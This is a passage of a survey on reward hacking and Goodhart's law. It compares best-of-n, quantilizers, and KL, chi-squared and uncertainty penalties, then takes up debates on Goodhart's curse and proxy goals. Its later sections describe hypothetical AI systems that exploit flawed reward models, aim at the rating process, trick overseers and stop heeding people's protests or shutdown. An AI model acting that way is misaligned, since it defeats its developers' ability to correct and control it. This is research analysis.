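| Top 20% | 4 | 0.41 | 1.19 |
| Top 10% | 9 | 0.21 | 1.49 |
| Top 1% | 99 | −3.0 | 2.27 |

Maximizing the penalized objective does not always give a positive lower bound on the improvement in V. If the bound is positive and the estimate of r is correct, V must have improved. Estimating r requires true values only for a sample of ordinary outputs from the base policy.

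For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to how often the agent is in each situation and takes each action there. They estimate the divergence with a second network that learns to distinguish the agent's behavior from the base policy's. Penalizing differences in individual actions is not enough, because small changes can add up. In a diabetes simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

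The table shows the true reward in three simulations, where higher is better. (The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.)

| Training | Traffic control | Pandemic response | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy, no optimization | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
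| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the glucose simulation, nearly all of the improvement over the usual KL penalty came from penalizing situations as well as actions, and little came from replacing KL with chi-squared. For a language model that gives single responses, penalizing situations as well as actions is the same as penalizing actions alone. In that setting, the chi-squared penalty reached 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, a gap smaller than the variation between the KL runs. The researchers also used the true reward to pick the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer who lacks the true reward couldn't do.

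### The dispute over best-of-n

Whether best-of-n needs replacing depends partly on how we judge the result. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, judge best-of-n by the average true value of the response it selects. They assume only that the reward model has a small mean squared error ε² on ordinary responses from the base model, and they compare each selection rule with some better policy.

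The performance of any selection rule is limited by coverage, C, which is one plus the chi-squared divergence of the better policy from the base model. Suppose the better policy picks at random from a set that contains one in sixteen of the base model's responses, so that C is 16. Suppose also the reward model's typical error, ε, is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. All the error could fall on the responses in that set, where the typical error would then be 0.4. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection rule there are cases where it loses at least √(Cε²)/4, or 0.1 here, compared with the better policy.

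With a well-chosen n, best-of-n comes close to this limit if the better policy never makes any response much more likely than the base model does. If these increases are small on average but large for some responses, best-of-n can fall well short of the limit. It also gets worse once n is too large. Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses a chi-squared penalty, which gives each response a weight that rises linearly with its score above a cut-off and is zero below it. The algorithm accepts or rejects sampled responses at random to match these weights. It achieves the best possible guarantee, up to constant factors, and drawing more samples doesn't weaken that guarantee, because the strength of the penalty no longer depends on n.

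In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n than the earlier paper did. They point out that developers often have data showing only which of two responses is better, not by how much. They therefore judge a rule by its win rate, the chance that its response beats a random one from the base model. They measure the reward model's error as the probability, ε, that it ranks two random responses wrongly.

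With these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier paper's examples where it is suboptimal rely on a few rare responses with very high values, which greatly affect the average but barely affect the win rate. When every answer is either right or wrong, the two measures agree, and Huang and colleagues had already recognized that a well-tuned best-of-n is optimal in that case.

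Best-of-n can still get worse when n is too large, because the bound on its losses includes a term that grows with n × ε. Sriraman and Block instead draw N responses and pick one at random from the best N/M, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. The bound on its loss compared with the better policy depends on M × ε and on how far that policy is from the base model, plus a term of order 1/N, so a larger sample only helps. If the reward model were perfect, the win rate would approach 95% for M = 10 and 99.5% for M = 100. Raising M from 10 to 100 therefore adds at most 4.5 percentage points to the win rate but multiplies the error term by ten. They also prove that the chi-squared method can have a much lower win rate than theirs. But because M needs tuning just as n does, they expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice.

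These results are compatible because they concern different goals. Win rate suits a chatbot whose responses vary modestly in quality. It is a poor measure when a few responses could do serious damage, because a rule that is slightly better 99 times in 100 and disastrous once still has a win rate of 99%. The average true value or a limit on expected harm is then a better guide.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, study when soft best-of-n is preferable. They express scores as percentiles and prove that the KL divergence is at most

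ln(N / (1 + (N − 1) × exp(−b))).

This never exceeds b, however many responses the rule draws. The bound on the regret of ordinary best-of-n depends on the reward model's largest error anywhere. The bound for the soft version depends on an average that gives large errors extra weight, plus a term for not always choosing the top-scoring response. The soft version therefore has the smaller bound when a few errors are far larger than the rest, and ordinary best-of-n has the smaller bound when the reward model is accurate. A smaller bound doesn't guarantee smaller regret, though. In an experiment with a weak reward model, best-of-n got worse as the number of responses grew. Smoothing reduced the decline, but the scores differed by only a few hundredths.

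### Penalizing uncertain scores

The methods so far treat two options with the same score alike. Pessimism subtracts a penalty proportional to each score's uncertainty. In the earlier example with options A and B, subtracting one standard deviation of the noise leaves both scores at 1. Any stronger penalty favors B, the better choice, and a weaker one favors A. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues showed that no single strength is right for every problem.

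Reward models do not usually report how uncertain they are. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate it by measuring how unusual a response looks to the reward model:

1. They freeze the reward model and record the hidden state, a long list of numbers, that one of its layers produces for each response.
2. They train a smaller network, the predictor, to reproduce these hidden states. The training examples are responses that the language model itself generated to ordinary prompts, with no labels showing which are correct.
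3. For a new response, they calculate the squared distance between the predicted and actual hidden states. This distance tends to be small for typical responses and large for unusual ones.
4. They rescale the distances and the reward scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on a separate set of responses, subtract λ times the distance from the score, and pick the response with the highest result.

A method from reinforcement learning encourages exploration by rewarding an agent for reaching situations its predictor handles badly. This technique does the reverse, using the same signal as a reason for caution. Calculating the signal takes about as much computation as calculating the reward score.

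Yu and colleagues tested this on up to 512 responses per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model. They trained the predictor only on questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. MATH-500 contains harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard contains reasoning tasks from other subjects. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best number of responses, then at 512.

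| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Reward score and penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combined rule cut the decline from 7.7 percentage points to 1.5. The paper says that accuracy rises steadily with the number of responses, but these figures show a small drop after the peak. On the other two datasets, the penalty worked better alone than with the reward score. On BigBench-Hard, the reward score was so misleading that accuracy still fell by 7.5 points under the combined rule.

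Even on GSM8K, the penalty alone came within 1.3 points of the combined rule's peak, so most of the benefit came from choosing typical responses. Two examples in the paper suggest why. The response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long and wrong, and ignored the required answer format. The combined rule ranked it 996th and chose a short, correct answer in the right format, which the reward model had ranked 976th. Part of the gain may therefore come from favoring a familiar format, which would help less where good answers vary in form.

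Accuracy depended somewhat on the penalty's strength. At 512 responses, it was 72.5% with 20% of the weight on the penalty, 80.2% with 60%, and 81.0% with 80%. Accuracy was at most 74.9% when the predictor was given the output of a random network to predict instead of the reward model's hidden states. A larger predictor reproduced the hidden states more accurately but gave slightly worse selections, because it also predicted them well for unusual responses.

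Yu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting where true values are a linear function of a response's features, the method's advantage over best-of-n grows at least in proportion to √(ln n). The proof assumes strong conditions on the reward model and the predictor. In practice, the method relies on the reward model's errors being larger for unusual responses. It can't detect an error that is common among typical responses, and it penalizes an excellent response if nothing similar appeared in the training data.

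### Adapting to the tail

Yu and colleagues criticize the chi-squared method for being too conservative when the reward model is reliable. *Best-of-Tails* tries to avoid this by adjusting the selection rule to each prompt. It scales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and gives a response with score U the weight

(1 + (a − 1) × U/λ)^(1/(a − 1)),

where λ controls how strongly the rule favors high scores and a lies between 1 and 2. As a approaches 1, the weight becomes exp(U/λ), as in soft best-of-n. At a = 2 it is a straight line, like the weights under a chi-squared penalty. With λ = 0.1, a response that scores 1 is about 148 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.5 under the exponential rule, but only 1.8 times as likely under the linear one.

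The method uses the top √N of the N scores to choose the parameter a. For each of these scores, it takes the logarithm of how many times closer to 1 the score is than the highest score outside the group. The average of these logarithms, κ, estimates the tail. The method then sets a = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is typically the median estimate across prompts. A larger κ makes the rule more cautious.

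*Best-of-Tails* calls a distribution heavy-tailed when many responses score near the maximum. This differs from the usual meaning, under which no bounded score has a heavy tail. The method therefore doesn't test for the rare, enormous errors that the heavy-tailed theorems describe. It also uses only the scores, which don't show whether a cluster near the top consists of good responses or overrated ones.

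In tests on math, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, the adaptive rule reached higher true rewards than the linear rule and avoided the decline seen in best-of-n with large samples. The reason for the improvement is unclear, because Gui and colleagues found evidence that the tail of the scores poorly predicts whether selection will be harmful. The tail estimate is also unreliable with fewer than about 50 responses, and choosing κ₀ and the other settings requires validation data.

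### Matching the method to what is known

Each method replaces a full model of the noise with some narrower piece of knowledge.

| What the chooser knows | Suitable rule | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The noise is normal, equally large for every option and independent of V | Highest score | Each further gain needs a much larger search |
| The distributions of the true values and of each option's noise | Highest posterior mean | A wrong prior can reverse the choice |
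| True values for a sample that includes very high scores | Best-of-n or soft best-of-n, tuned on the sample | The tuning may fail beyond the range of the sample |
| Ordinary options rarely cause harm | Quantilizer | Expected harm can still rise by a factor of 1/q |
| The correlation between U and V among ordinary options | Chi-squared penalty | The guarantee runs out under strong selection |
| Unusual options have larger errors | Uncertainty penalty | It rejects good options that are unusual |
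| Only the scores | None with a general guarantee | Adapting to the scores' tail may help, but can mislead |

How much this knowledge is worth depends on the noise. If it is normal and equally large for every option, the highest score and the highest posterior mean pick the same one. With 10,000 options and the rare errors of 20 points, the difference is large:

| Rule | Average V of the chosen option |
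|---|---|
| Highest of all 10,000 scores | 1.1 |
| Highest of 200 scores | 2.5 |
| Random choice from the top 1% of scores | 2.5 |
| Highest posterior mean | 3.9 |

The posterior mean does best because someone who knows that every error is exactly 20 points can recognize and subtract the errors. Limiting the search or choosing from the top 1% requires only a rough idea of how rare the errors are, and either method still more than doubles the average true value obtained by taking the highest score.

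## Whether the noise model fits an AI pursuing a proxy goal

An AI that pursues a goal in the world chooses among plans. For each plan, U is how well it achieves the goal the developers managed to give the AI, and V is how well it achieves what they wanted. The error is still U − V, but people disagree about whether it behaves like noise.

### Goodhart's curse

Yudkowsky coined the name "Goodhart's curse" for the optimizer's curse applied to an AI's goal. Even if the proxy U is right on average, a powerful AI that maximizes it will tend to pick plans that U rates too highly, even if the AI is not malicious or looking for errors. The search is especially likely to end on plans that U measures badly, as in Yudkowsky's example above of five good options and five very noisy bad ones. A more capable AI searches more plans and can find smaller flaws in U, so a goal that worked well in a weak system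 may fail in a strong one.

An obvious remedy is to have the AI treat U as an estimate and improve it. Yudkowsky replies that this deals with only part of the error. Let T be the goal as the developers formally defined it, such as "whatever this procedure infers from human brains", and let U be the AI's current estimate of T. Then

U − V = (U − T) + (T − V).

Learning more about T shrinks the first part but can't remove the second, which is a mistake in the definition. Learning can even make matters worse. An AI that is unsure about T has reason to be cautious and to treat people's protests as evidence, but it loses that reason once it knows T precisely. In Yudkowsky's example, the definition implies that people most want heroin, and an AI that has finished studying the brain learns nothing more from someone shouting "stop".

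He makes the same argument about safeguards. If the AI avoids plans whose value it is unsure of, the search favors plans that it is wrongly sure about. If developers ask for "mild" optimization, which stops well short of the best-scoring plan, the search favors any drastic plan that meets their definition of mild. If they make the AI extremely cautious, it might never act. They would then be tempted to relax the caution in cases that seem safe, which requires another definition.

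The argument shows where to expect failures but not how bad they will be. Yudkowsky himself thinks mild optimization could prevent much of the damage if it worked most of the time. Some safeguards also don't depend on finding every error in the score. A quantilizer limits how much more likely any plan becomes than it was under the base distribution, so its guarantee holds even if U has errors, but it doesn't protect against a dangerous base distribution.

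### Why the proxy may still be the best guide

An AI's choice can be good even if it turns out worse than the AI expected. An AI that could only tell which of two plans has the higher U would not forecast their value at all, but it would choose the same plans as an AI whose forecasts are too optimistic. Any danger must therefore come from how U ranks the plans.

That ranking can be the best one available. For example, if U and V are jointly normal and positively correlated, the plan with the highest U also has the highest expected V. Yudkowsky concedes this example in his account of the curse, and adds that nobody had yet convincingly set out the exact conditions for the curse. Kwa and colleagues have since proved tail theorems that give some of those conditions for independent noise.

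The example assumes that the relation between U and V stays the same for extreme plans. Yudkowsky's counterexample is an AI that maximizes smiles because smiles usually indicate happiness. Making people happy would produce more smiles, but filling the universe with microscopic smiling faces would produce vastly more smiles and no happiness. A sample of ordinary plans would show the correlation between smiles and happiness but include nothing like the microscopic faces.

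### Are errors in a goal independent of its true value?

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy raised this problem in a review of the model behind the tail theorems. She welcomed the mathematics but found it implausible that V and X are independent. A proxy usually works in the ordinary situations that led people to choose it, but elsewhere it may be unrelated to V or even opposed to it. For example, an expert can normally judge a research proposal well, but that judgment may be worthless if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. Kosoy does not expect that failure to resemble independent noise.

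The noise model's creators agreed, in reply to similar objections, that independence is a very strong assumption. They defended writing U as V + X, which is always possible, and said X has a natural meaning when U leaves out part of V or includes something extra, such as points for tricking an overseer. They had chosen to study the regressional effect, though one of them considered "extremal Goodhart" more important overall, which is Manheim and Garrabrant's name for failures that appear when optimization pushes a system into unfamiliar territory.

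The two meanings given for X lead to different results. Suppose first that U includes something extra, so that U = V + C, where C is independent of V and averages zero. This is exactly the noise model. Now suppose that V = A + B and that U leaves out B, so that U = A. If B is independent of A and averages zero, a plan that scores 3 is worth 3 on average. U is then calibrated, so selecting for a high score causes no expected disappointment. Leaving something out does harm when raising A tends to lower B, which is likely if both need the same resources.

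Human ratings add another kind of dependence. Yudkowsky argues that people who rate an AI's behavior make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns to predict their ratings perfectly will also learn the errors. The verifier experiments described earlier support part of this, since errors the model could learn to reproduce often did far more harm than random ones.

### Generalization or approximation

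John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, puts the objection differently in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue with Eli Tyre. He says that Goodhart problems are about generalization, not approximation. A goal that is slightly wrong everywhere is safe to maximize, he argues, and the danger comes from a goal that is accurate in familiar cases and wildly wrong elsewhere. To prove that the slightly wrong goal is safe, suppose that U is never off by more than ε, and let b be the truly best plan and c the plan with the highest score.

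1. The best plan scores at least V(b) − ε.
2. Plan c scores at least as much as b, so U(c) ≥ V(b) − ε.
3. The true value of c is at most ε below its score, so V(c) ≥ V(b) − 2ε.

Regret is therefore at most 2ε, however many plans the AI searches. If the score is never off by more than 1 point, the highest-scoring plan is at most 2 points worse than the best one.

Small errors everywhere are enough for safety, but they aren't necessary. When Wentworth made a similar claim, one of the noise model's creators replied by pointing to the theorem for light-tailed, independent noise, which puts no limit on how large the errors can be.

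Tyre doubts that every case is about generalization. At 20 he decided to maximize the number of pages he read per day, and he ended up reading lighter books. He thought the metric simply captured his aim imperfectly. Wentworth's theorem doesn't resolve the question, because it limits regret only to 2ε, where ε is the proxy's maximum error, and that limit is too loose to be useful when ε is large. If books differ in value by at most 10 points and the page count can misjudge a book by 6, the limit is 12 points, which is more than anyone could lose by picking the worst book. Page counts may have been a fair guide to the books Tyre used to read and a poor guide to the ones he switched to, in which case the metric was imperfect and also failed to generalize.

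The distinction still matters for choosing a remedy. More ratings of familiar plans can reduce small errors, but they may reveal nothing about new kinds of plans. Tyre suggests that a trillion varied examples of happy situations might specify the concept in every respect that matters. Wentworth agrees that an AI would probably learn a humanlike concept of happiness, even without labeled examples, but he worries that the AI would not pursue it. He expects strong training on human ratings to produce an AI that aims at the rating process itself.

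### Building the uncertainty into the goal

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues that developers can reduce the problem by telling the AI what they know about the errors in its goal. In *All I know is Goodhart*, he takes the case where they know only that maximizing the proxy is harmful. (He writes U for the true objective and V for the proxy, the reverse of the usage here.)

1. The true value of a plan is U − X. If the AI considers any pattern of errors exactly as likely as its opposite, the errors cancel and the expected true value is U. The AI therefore maximizes the proxy, just as if it had no doubts.
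2. Now add the knowledge that the highest-scoring plan, c, is worse than some default plan, d, so that V(c) < V(d).
3. Substituting U − X for V gives X(c) − X(d) > U(c) − U(d). The error must favor c by more than the whole difference in score.
4. If one pattern of errors meets this condition, its opposite cannot, so the condition rules out at least half of the possibilities. The remaining errors no longer cancel, and the AI maximizes U minus their average.

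Armstrong's example is a factory that wants nails but counts straight pieces of metal. An AI with symmetric doubts gives equal weight to two possible true goals: the number of nails, and twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails. Nobody wants the second goal, and the added condition excludes it.

A commenter on the post pointed out that one such fact achieves little. Suppose the default plan scores 0, the highest-scoring plan scores 100, and a different metal-making plan scores 99. If the AI treats the errors of different plans as unrelated, it will respond to learning that the plan that scores 100 is bad by choosing the one that scores 99. The developers would have to tell it that all plans with such high scores are suspect, which may be a complicated way of asking for a moderate score.

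Another commenter showed that even quite detailed knowledge may not be enough to determine when to stop. Suppose that V = x + 2y, the proxy counts only x, and x and y draw on a shared pool of 20 units.

| x | y | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 22 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Raising x helps while there are spare units and does harm once it takes units from y. Even if an AI knew that V was the sum of x and one missing term, and that some limit existed, it couldn't tell when to stop raising x without knowing the size of the pool and how much y mattered. If y mattered less than x, the AI should never stop raising x.

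### When the uncertainty itself is wrong

Armstrong's wider program aims to include much more knowledge than this. Its ideal version has a strong justification, because an AI with correct beliefs about V and the errors should pick the plan with the highest posterior mean and needs no separate rule for mildness.

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski withdraws his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional effect. To defeat it, the AI's estimates have to be calibrated, and Bayesian updating guarantees this only if the true situation is among the hypotheses the AI considers. Experience can correct estimates that the AI tests often, but it does little to correct estimates of extreme plans that the AI has rarely or never encountered.

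Including the true goal among the hypotheses may not be enough either. Suppose the AI gives the true goal a weight of 10% and a wrong goal 90%, and has 100 units of resources to divide. If each goal's value is proportional to the resources it receives, the AI puts all 100 units into the wrong goal. The weights set the rate at which the AI trades one goal against the other, rather than reserving a share of resources for each. For the same reason, an AI that is equally unsure whether to make paperclips or staples would make something that serves as both only if it used less than twice the material of a single-purpose item.

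Armstrong replied that the result depends on diminishing returns. If each goal's value is the square root of its resources, the AI gives the true goal 1.2 units out of 100, which is enough for 11% of its maximum value. *When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) also considers an agent that doesn't know which of several levers pays out and never sees the results. It maximizes expected value by always pulling the lever most likely to pay out. When value is proportional to resources, putting everything into one option can be the right response to uncertainty, but it is a poor design for an AI whose probabilities may be wrong.

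A wrong noise model can do as much damage as a wrong list of goals. In one example from the *AISC team report*, true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Each plan's error is also normal, but its standard deviation is drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.3. This mixture gives the errors a heavy tail. An AI that knew the overall variance of the noise but assumed that every score was equally reliable would expect a plan that scored 5 to be worth 4.2. Such a plan is worth about 1.7 on average, and plans with much higher scores are worth even less. Only about one plan in 10,000 scores this high, so a small test would probably miss the problem.

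Armstrong accepts that the true goal has to be among the hypotheses. He hopes to guarantee this by defining the goal as the result of a specified process for working out a person's preferences. But this guarantees only that the AI can learn T. If the process is flawed, the difference T − V remains, and the AI's probabilities may not reflect it.

### Goals that leave something out

A proxy can fail even without noise. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a proxy that perfectly measures some of the things people value and ignores the rest. For example, a content recommender might count advertising revenue and the quality of engagement but ignore diversity and the well-being of the community. In the model, more of anything people value is always better but uses up some limited resource.

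If the AI settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy ignores ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the AI could lower an ignored attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, and improve its score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove when this can make V arbitrarily low for any such proxy. An ignored attribute must be able to fall far enough, and a condition called compactness must hold. Roughly, compactness means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

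In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. In his example, V is x + y, where x might be happiness and y beauty. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit 2^x + 2^y to 20. An AI that maximizes x alone ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so V ≈ 4.25. That is a fall from 6 if the world started at x = y = 3, but a slight rise from 4 if it started at x = y = 2. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't establish that the proxy makes things worse than they were. It also fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, although a proxy can still do harm in such a world.

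Neth proposes a simpler condition, "Actual Balance", which holds when some ignored attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. In that case, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The first starting point meets this condition, since V can't exceed 4.25 when y is zero, but the second does not. This seems a better test, and developers can apply it to a particular goal by asking whether any gain elsewhere could make up for losing what the goal ignores. However, it covers only the eventual outcome, not how soon V will start to fall.

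In both versions, attributes compete for resources, so the AI can leave the world worse than it found it, even with a proxy that has no measurement error. With independent noise, strong selection can waste the effort of searching, but the chosen plan is never worse on average than a random one. Both versions also make the strong assumption that every gain uses up resources. This rules out cases where improving one attribute makes another easier to provide, although better health, for example, often makes people more productive. An AI may therefore find it harder than the model implies to increase one thing people value while sacrificing others, at least until it becomes capable enough.

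Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies: keeping the attributes that the proxy ignores constant, or letting people update the proxy as the world changes. Under some further assumptions, combining the two brings V to its maximum. Neth objects that this requires measuring the very attributes that were too hard to include in the proxy. He suggests, more modestly, stopping the AI when V is falling and then looking for a better proxy. People would need to know only whether V was rising or falling, but the AI would have to let them switch it off.

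### How much information a safe goal needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a goal must convey about people's preferences before it is safe to maximize. They consider goals that score outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. The designers fix the goal, and the AI then learns how the world works and finds the plan with the highest expected score.

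Their argument starts from a difference between random behavior and competent pursuit of a random goal. A robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies still, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximized an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to do so. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold t, set somewhere between these two cases. Let r be roughly the value that results from maximizing a goal unrelated to people's preferences. (More exactly, r adds half a standard deviation to the average.) Let p be the best chance, averaged over possible worlds, that a capable AI could bring about any one particular outcome. To avoid catastrophe, the goal must contain at least

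(1/p) × D

bits of information about people's preferences. Here D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability t and one that does so with probability r. For t = 0.5 and r = 0.001, D is about 4 bits.

A simplified case shows where the formula comes from. All outcomes are sorted at random into 1/p groups, only one of which will turn out to be achievable. The AI will find out which group that is and choose the highest-scoring outcome in it. The designers don't know the group in advance, so if t is 0.5, their goal has to rank a safe outcome highest in about half the groups. This takes an average of about 4 bits per group when only one outcome in 1,000 is safe.

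If p is one in a million, the goal needs about 4 million bits. That is only half a megabyte, but it would take at least 4 million yes-or-no answers from people. Marklund and colleagues say that, for an AI that maintains software, fully describing one possible future might take terabytes, and a safe goal might have to cover millions or billions of futures. This seems to overstate the requirement, because picking out an acceptable outcome can take very little information even if describing it takes terabytes. If one outcome in 1,000 is acceptable, about 10 bits are enough. The bound reaches terabytes per outcome only if acceptable outcomes are almost unimaginably rare.

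The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into known clusters, where all outcomes in a cluster have the same value, and p becomes the chance of reaching a cluster. If the AI could reach some cluster half the time, the bound in the example would fall to about 8 bits. Marklund and colleagues expect clusters to be about as hard to reach as single outcomes, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable in the same circumstances. That may be true of narrow clusters but is much less plausible for broad ones. How much their argument matters in practice therefore depends largely on Wentworth's question of how well a goal generalizes.

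When the options are plans, pursuing a proxy goal also does more harm than independent noise could, since such noise at worst makes the choice as bad as a random plan. Suppose that 90% of random plans lead to safe outcomes, because most plans lead to the same few ordinary results, but only one achievable outcome in 1,000 is safe. Maximizing an unrelated goal amounts to picking an achievable outcome at random, so it is safe only 0.1% of the time. The AI does far worse than a random plan because it is competent enough to reach outcomes that random plans almost never produce.

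Lighter optimization can reverse the result. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any limit on the number of bits in a goal, however small, some goal within that limit improves on uninformed behavior if a strong enough KL penalty keeps the AI close to that behavior. The proof requires that some of the best uninformed plans can turn out better than others, and it doesn't establish how strong the penalty should be. The theorems also concern an AI that explicitly maximizes a fixed goal. Developers often stop training early and deploy a system with fixed parameters, and it's an open question whether such a system would behave as if it were maximizing a fixed goal.
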